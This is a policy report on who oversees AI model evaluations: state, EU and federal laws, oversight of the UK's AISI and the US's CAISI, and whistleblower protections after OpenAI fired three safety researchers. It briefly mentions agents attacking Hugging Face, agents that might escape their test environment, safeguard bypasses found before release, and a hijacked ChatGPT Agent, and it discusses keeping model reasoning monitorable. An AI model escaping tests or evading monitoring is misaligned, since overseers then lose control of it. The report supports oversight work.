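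Discovery has limits too. Lawyers' confidential advice is usually protected, just as Anthropic withholds it from METR. Judges often issue protective orders that keep trade secrets out of public files, and a settlement could end the case before a trial made the evidence public. The state's lawyers are looking for proof of their claims, so they may ignore evidence that would interest a safety researcher but has no bearing on the case. Discovery also happens after the damage, and even a quick lawsuit would take far longer than the few weeks in which a company decides whether to release a model.

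Litigation could also make voluntary evaluation harder. A non-disclosure agreement does not generally protect an evaluator from a subpoena, so notes that METR or Apollo took inside a company might end up with prosecutors or regulators. A company worried about this might show evaluators less. But if a company expects a court to see its records eventually, it has less to gain from hiding a problem from evaluators now.

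### What binds, and when

| Instrument | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments, and explain redactions | $1 million per violation | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers evaluate models with systemic risk; the Commission can demand access and test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; some older models have until August 2027 |
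| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure much like California's, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit, with a redacted report published within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits begin 1 January 2028; registration with the state begins a year earlier |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for IVOs; companies choose whether to use them | An IVO can lose its designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
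| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register and meet independence rules | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Begins 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Promised by signatories |
| White House Accord | Six companies accept internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Promised |
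| Federal audit bill | Independent security audits of the most powerful models | Depends on the final text | Proposed; under debate in mid-November |

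## Who checks the government's own testers?

Government testers have no AI product to sell, but they may have other reasons to soften or withhold a finding. Like private evaluators, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI depend on companies for access, so they may prefer to keep a harsh judgement private. In 2024 AISI described evaluators both as an independent check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" to developers.

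The institutes also answer to politicians. A minister hoping to attract AI investment might want a reassuring report, and a government in a dispute with a company might want a damning one. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April 2026 partly because the administration disliked Anthropic.

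A government may also want to use a weakness that its testers discover. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can exploit it, and Britain and the United States have both published procedures for deciding when to tell the manufacturer. A way to hijack a foreign official's AI agent could be just as useful to a spy. Neither institute is known to have held back such a finding, though outsiders would be unlikely to notice if one had. CAISI told OpenAI about the attack on ChatGPT Agent immediately.

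### Parliament and AISI

AISI is part of a government department, so a minister answers for it in Parliament, but it was not created by an Act of Parliament. Its department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government scrapped that department and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*.

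Parliament can question the minister, who decides how much to reveal. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords claimed that AISI had found ways past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences. She neither confirmed nor denied the claim about the safeguards.

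Select committees, which examine the government's work, can ask for papers and hear evidence in private. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's main job was to examine AISI's old department, though it can also look at how other departments use scientific evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*. A different committee examines the Cabinet Office, so it is now less clear which one is responsible for AISI. Committee members do not normally have security clearance, and civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers.

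Even arranging a meeting can be difficult. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July 2026 and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI offered a date during a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI had just changed departments and was dealing with its own security incident, so the delay may have been due to disorganisation rather than evasion. The delay still left the committee without evidence it said it needed to finish an inquiry.

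The Intelligence and Security Committee is better placed to hear secrets because its members can see classified material. It oversees MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as well as some security work in other departments, listed in a memorandum with the prime minister. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the committee can examine the centre's side of its work with AISI. It could examine the rest of AISI's work only if the memorandum covered it. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports.

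The National Audit Office has a legal right to the documents it needs to audit a department, and this right could give its staff access to AISI's confidential files. It examines whether the government spends money properly and gets good value, but may not question the merits of policy. Auditors could find, for example, that AISI spent two months testing a model and that nobody used the results, but they would need outside experts to tell whether the results were right.

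### Congress and CAISI

The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee CAISI's parent agency. Both can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls that power. In an August letter about a different research programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that, as the minority, they could not compel an official to testify.

That has left them writing letters. In October Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the Commerce Department until 6 November to answer her outstanding oversight requests, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology. Her announcement did not mention CAISI, but a department that ignores all her requests is unlikely to answer questions about its most sensitive tests.

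The November elections should change this. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and from January they will control the committees and their subpoena power. Many have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. The committees could compete to hold hearings about the companies and never examine the government's testers.

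Two auditors could look more closely. The Commerce Department's inspector general investigates the department from inside and reports to both Congress and the commerce secretary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Both can employ people with clearance. A 2022 law set a precedent by directing the inspector general to review research security policies at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as House Science Committee Democrats (2026) noted in another letter.

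Auditors would not have to repeat CAISI's tests or even read all its reports. Suppose CAISI had completed 40 evaluations and someone had softened four of the reports. An auditor who compared ten randomly chosen reports with the original results would have this chance of picking at least one of the four:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

Checking 20 reports would raise the chance to about 95%. This works only if the auditor has a complete list of the evaluations and can recognise a softened report.

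Classified testing is harder to oversee. The executive order of June 2026 has the National Security Agency (NSA) administer the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The GAO cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, so oversight of the NSA falls mainly to its own inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, which work mostly in secret.

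CAISI is a civilian agency and used to share its findings with other researchers. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

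### What the public can request

Anyone can ask either government for documents, but several exemptions cover the institutes' work:

| Information | Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 | US Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and national security | Anything that GCHQ or another security body supplied, or that relates to one, is exempt; other national security information is exempt if the public interest favours secrecy | Properly classified information is exempt |
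| Company secrets | Exempt if release would breach a duty of confidence, or if it would harm commercial interests and the public interest favours secrecy | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company are exempt |
| Advice and drafts | Exempt if they concern the making of policy and the public interest favours secrecy | Drafts and recommendations made before a decision are generally exempt |

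The duty of confidence in Britain and the commercial exemption in America both cover information that a company supplied, so there is a better legal argument for releasing a score that AISI or CAISI measured itself. A government could still refuse if releasing it would reveal a trade secret or harm national security. Someone who disagrees with a refusal can appeal to the Information Commissioner in Britain or sue in the United States, where a judge can read the documents in private.

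Outsiders have almost no access to AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI may refuse to confirm that a document exists if doing so would reveal GCHQ's involvement.

### Access without power

A company can stop giving either institute its models, and neither institute can block a release. The member of the Lords who raised the safeguards on Mythos and Fable called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models.

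British ministers have repeatedly declined to commit to such powers. When asked about them, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) gave much the same answer about compulsory safety assessments and said AISI's role is to build evidence for government decisions. The minister in the Lords also argued that developers give AISI early access because they respect it.

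AISI tested both models before release, which is some evidence for the minister's view. But regulators that oversee particular uses, such as medicine or banking, are poorly placed to stop a company from releasing a general-purpose model that helps with weapons. A legal right to test models would also make AISI depend less on companies' respect, even if AISI could not block a release.

The American order also expressly gives no authority for compulsory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. But the US government has other powers. In June it used export controls against Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer reported that the results had little influence on the decision, which was shaped by a struggle among the president's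 advisers. The government can therefore block a model with little input from its testers, and the public has no test report to help it judge whether the block was justified.

### New names and new missions

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, said in a letter that AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But he also insisted that its work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because three of the four priorities AISI had listed four months earlier (misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards) fit the new name well.

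The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that superficial checks in the name of security could get systems approved before they were ready. It called for independent evaluation that was "insulated from industry partnerships".

The American change was sharper. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI's new tasks included looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

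Even CAISI's new mission has not reliably predicted what it publishes. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026 Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing this information, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Because the plan requires publication only "as appropriate", it is hard to prove that anyone violated it.

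### When governments test together

A second government can catch mistakes that the first one missed, and it is harder for one minister to influence both. AISI and its American counterpart have run joint tests, and an international network of institutes carried out a larger exercise on AI agents, which AISI announced in July 2025. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and it aimed to improve test methods, not to certify any model.

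Such exercises matter because two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model. AISI's 2024 account of its methods gives several reasons. Testers may word their instructions differently, give the model different tools, choose another "temperature" (a setting that controls how varied its answers are), or use different AI systems to grade the answers.

Chance produces differences too. Suppose two institutes each run 200 tasks, and the model succeeds at 40% of them in one country and 48% in the other. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is:

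√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

A gap of up to about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the institutes would have no reason yet to suspect each other's methods.

Matching scores can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, pointed out that an AI agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process. Two institutes that checked only the booking would agree and both miss the mistake.

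Secrecy limits what partners can compare. Intelligence services usually let the country that supplied a secret decide who else may see it. If CAISI gave AISI a classified finding on those terms, AISI could not publish it, and a British committee might never learn of it. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 avoided much of this problem because the model was Chinese and its weights were public. Joint tests of unreleased American models would be a more valuable check, but the results would be much harder to publish.

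### Proposals for reform

The most advanced American proposal is a bill by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI permanently in law. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year, require an annual report to two congressional committees, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

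The bill would do little to open CAISI's work to the public. The director "may" publish an evaluation but is not required to. Any information a company provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. If a court decided that such information included an unreleased model's answers, the company could block publication of an evaluation based on them. Federal and state governments also could not use the company's information to regulate the activity it relates to.

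The annual report would have to describe CAISI's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and any new AI capabilities that affect national security. The bill does not require the report to list the models CAISI tested, the companies that refused access, or the results it withheld, and it does not create a panel of outside reviewers with security clearance. Britain has a similar role for terrorism law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is not a government employee but can see secret documents, and publishes reports on how the laws are working.

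Other proposals would change the institutes' money, powers or position:

- **More money.** Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it needs more resources and wants experts to join for "tours of duty". This would bring in skills, but also testers who expect to return to industry.
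- **A larger role.** Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private bodies that audit AI companies. The commerce secretary would still appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).
- **Outside audits.** The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would put the centre into law and require reports and audits by the GAO and inspectors general, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary.
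- **A different department.** Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting business can conflict with safety.
- **More distance from ministers.** Britain's government once planned a bill that would make AISI an "arm's length" body, as eWeek reported. Such bodies usually have their own boards, which would make it harder for a minister to interfere in a particular report.

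A law can protect an institute from a sudden change of policy only if someone enforces it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to publish its annual reports online. In 2026 it put them, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to find patterns of weakness in the reports. The defence secretary had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Two Democrats in Congress wrote to him demanding an explanation.

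## What can an insider do who believes a finding is being suppressed?

Evaluators can report that a company refused a request, but they may never learn that it left something out of what it gave them. When outside investigators studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, their early transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the rest out on purpose, and the investigators noticed the gap themselves. If a company did hide records, evaluators might depend on an employee who had seen the full set and was willing to speak to learn of it.

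Compartmentation means that few employees could notice that a finding is being suppressed, and those few are easy to identify. If only four people know about a project, an anonymous complaint about it must have come from one of them.

Employees may also know about warnings that a company doesn't mention to outsiders. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two of its employees had told executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives allegedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The letter cites The New York Times for this, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers without mentioning the warnings.

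### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three had worked on a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. In summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down fewer of the steps.

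Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak to him about it.

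Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Greenblatt took part. Korbak says he told colleagues he was worried that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

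On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

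OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October, it said its investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR in a statement that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

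Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Neither accepted this as the real reason. Korbak believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought the real reason was that the three researchers had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

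Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it didn't. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

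### What is still disputed

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The disappearing messages prove little. An employer looking for a leak would naturally find them suspicious, but Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If the chats were innocent, deleting them may also have destroyed the evidence of that.

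Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the researchers' own letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. There are no reports that OpenAI fired anyone for signing it, which supports the company's claim that it does not punish people for raising concerns. But a company could tolerate a petition and still punish employees who worked closely with outsiders. Balesni wasn't sure of the motive for the firings, and in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he says part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep.

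The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not stop, and METR was one of the four evaluators it announced in November, although on narrow terms. Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking to outsiders, is harder to check. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to do so. thezvi thought the dismissals might discourage employees from talking to the new evaluators.

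In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. The three are not known to have sued, so no court has examined either side's evidence.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

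The public learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. These forbid criticism of the company and can restrict even opinions based on public facts, so they go further than a promise to keep secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman said that the provision allowing the company to cancel equity "should never have been" in any document and that he had not known about it (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*).

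That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

- drop non-disparagement agreements;
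- create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- let employees share concerns with the public without retaliation.

Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* quotes OpenAI's reply that rigorous debate was crucial and that the company had a record of holding back technology until safeguards were ready.

### Which disclosures the law protects

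California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53 by the company, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which has the same threshold of casualties and damage as in the Illinois Act. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel.

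Suppose an engineer knows that her company removed the worst transcripts before giving the rest to evaluators. If the company then published a misleading account of the risks, she could report a breach of the law. If it published nothing false, she would probably have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. And if she built models rather than assessed their risks, SB 53's protection might not cover her.

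The law also makes it easier to challenge a dismissal. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If the three OpenAI researchers' internal warnings about monitoring counted as protected reports, a lawsuit could force the company to produce the evidence it has so far only described.

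No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's threshold of catastrophic risk. They consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape their test environment and told a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because most states, though not New York, cover only reports of legal violations.

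The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill offers no financial reward and gives employees six years to make a claim. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November.

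The EU's AI Office runs a secure online channel where people with a professional connection to a model's developer can report breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, through each member state's law. The Directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in some cases it protects people who go public, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. However, an employee dismissed in San Francisco would have trouble relying on European employment law.

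None of these laws lists private evaluators among the people an employee may report to. SB 53 lists government authorities and certain people inside the company, and the federal bill has a similar list that adds members of Congress. An American trade-secrets law of 2016 lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but its immunity does not cover disclosures to METR or Apollo. An employee who speaks to an evaluator is therefore safe mainly when the company has authorised the conversation.

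There may be one way around this in Europe. The directive allows a company to have an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel. If a company gave that job to its embedded evaluator, a report to the evaluator could count as an internal report.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Protection | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | SB 53 protects safety staff who report covered dangers through the company's process | Managers may ignore the report, and a small team makes its author easy to guess |
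| Board | Probably similar in California, if directors count as having authority over the employee | Directors may rely on the executives the complaint is about |
| Regulator | The strongest, if the concern fits the law | The law may not cover the concern, and officials may act slowly or lack expertise |
| Embedded evaluator | No specific whistleblower protection; depends on the company's permission | Dismissal for sharing secrets; the evaluator may have to involve the company or be unable to publish |
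| Press | Very little in the United States; conditional in the EU | Dismissal, a lawsuit, and secrets reaching competitors |

An internal report is often the quickest way to correct an honest mistake, such as a missing folder of transcripts. It also lets the company explain, which matters because compartmentation may keep relevant information from the employee. But the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about monitoring did reach executives, and their warnings apparently changed little.

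An insider who wants to go to the board needs a confidential way to reach it. After OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an investigation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the investigation gave employees no confidential way to share information. Talking to a board member did not protect Balesni from dismissal, though nobody has established that the conversation contributed to it. An embedded evaluator such as Transluce, which can approach a board committee directly, might be able to pass on an employee's concern without naming the employee.

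The California attorney general is suing OpenAI and says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, so he has a particular interest in hearing from its employees. An employee who knew which records existed could tell the attorney general's lawyers what to ask for. A federal regulator might be less useful for a purely scientific complaint, such as an evaluator using a flawed sample.

An outside evaluator is better placed than almost any official to understand a complaint about a suppressed finding, and may be able to check it the same day. Telling an evaluator is therefore the most useful option for many suppressed findings, though it is currently also one of the most dangerous for the employee. Apollo can ask OpenAI to let it speak to someone who isn't on the approved list, but an employee who fears retaliation may not want the company to know about that request.

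The press has the most power to embarrass a company, as coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements showed. But journalists may not be able to judge a technical finding, and nobody can take back a published secret. An employee can reduce the risk of exposing a secret by giving opinions and leaving out confidential facts. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. That warning did not depend on revealing a trade secret. It would be much harder to warn that evaluators had seen only half the evidence without revealing confidential facts.

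### What a company may fairly control

A company has good reasons to control what employees tell outsiders. A new architecture could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and in the United States a company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it does not take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies also have reason to fear spies. The Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals there. If employees send work messages through private apps, investigators may be unable to find out what they revealed.

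These reasons justify rules about what employees may share and which channels they use, but they don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell three employees, in writing, which information they had mishandled. The employees already knew what they had shared. If the company worried that they would publish its explanation, it could have asked an independent person bound to secrecy to review the evidence and say whether it supported the dismissals.

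Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo instead limits which employees may talk. Anthropic's approach is safer for an honest employee, who can check a list of forbidden subjects before speaking instead of asking a manager for permission. But the employee would still not be allowed to share a suppressed finding about the model's architecture.

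A company could narrow that gap by letting one or two evaluators hear anything, on its premises, while keeping the right to redact trade secrets from their reports. It would have to trust those evaluators more, but it already trusts its own employees with the same information. The House Democrats asked Altman for a broader promise, that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. This might be too loose as a general rule, since almost any fact about a model's design could relate to safety. It would work better if it also specified who could receive the information.

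The private interviews that METR has called for would help only if employees could attend without drawing suspicion. One way would be for evaluators to choose people at random, so that an invitation revealed nothing about who had complained. Suppose that 5 of 200 employees know about a missing set of records and would mention it in private. If the evaluators interviewed 30 of the 200, the chance of meeting at least one of the five would be:

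1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167 × 166) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.56

Interviewing 60 people would raise the chance to about 84%. Evaluators could raise it further by choosing more people from the teams that prepared their data, as long as they interviewed enough of each team to hide who had spoken. They would also have to write their reports carefully, because a detail known to only five people could identify the source even if the interview had been private.
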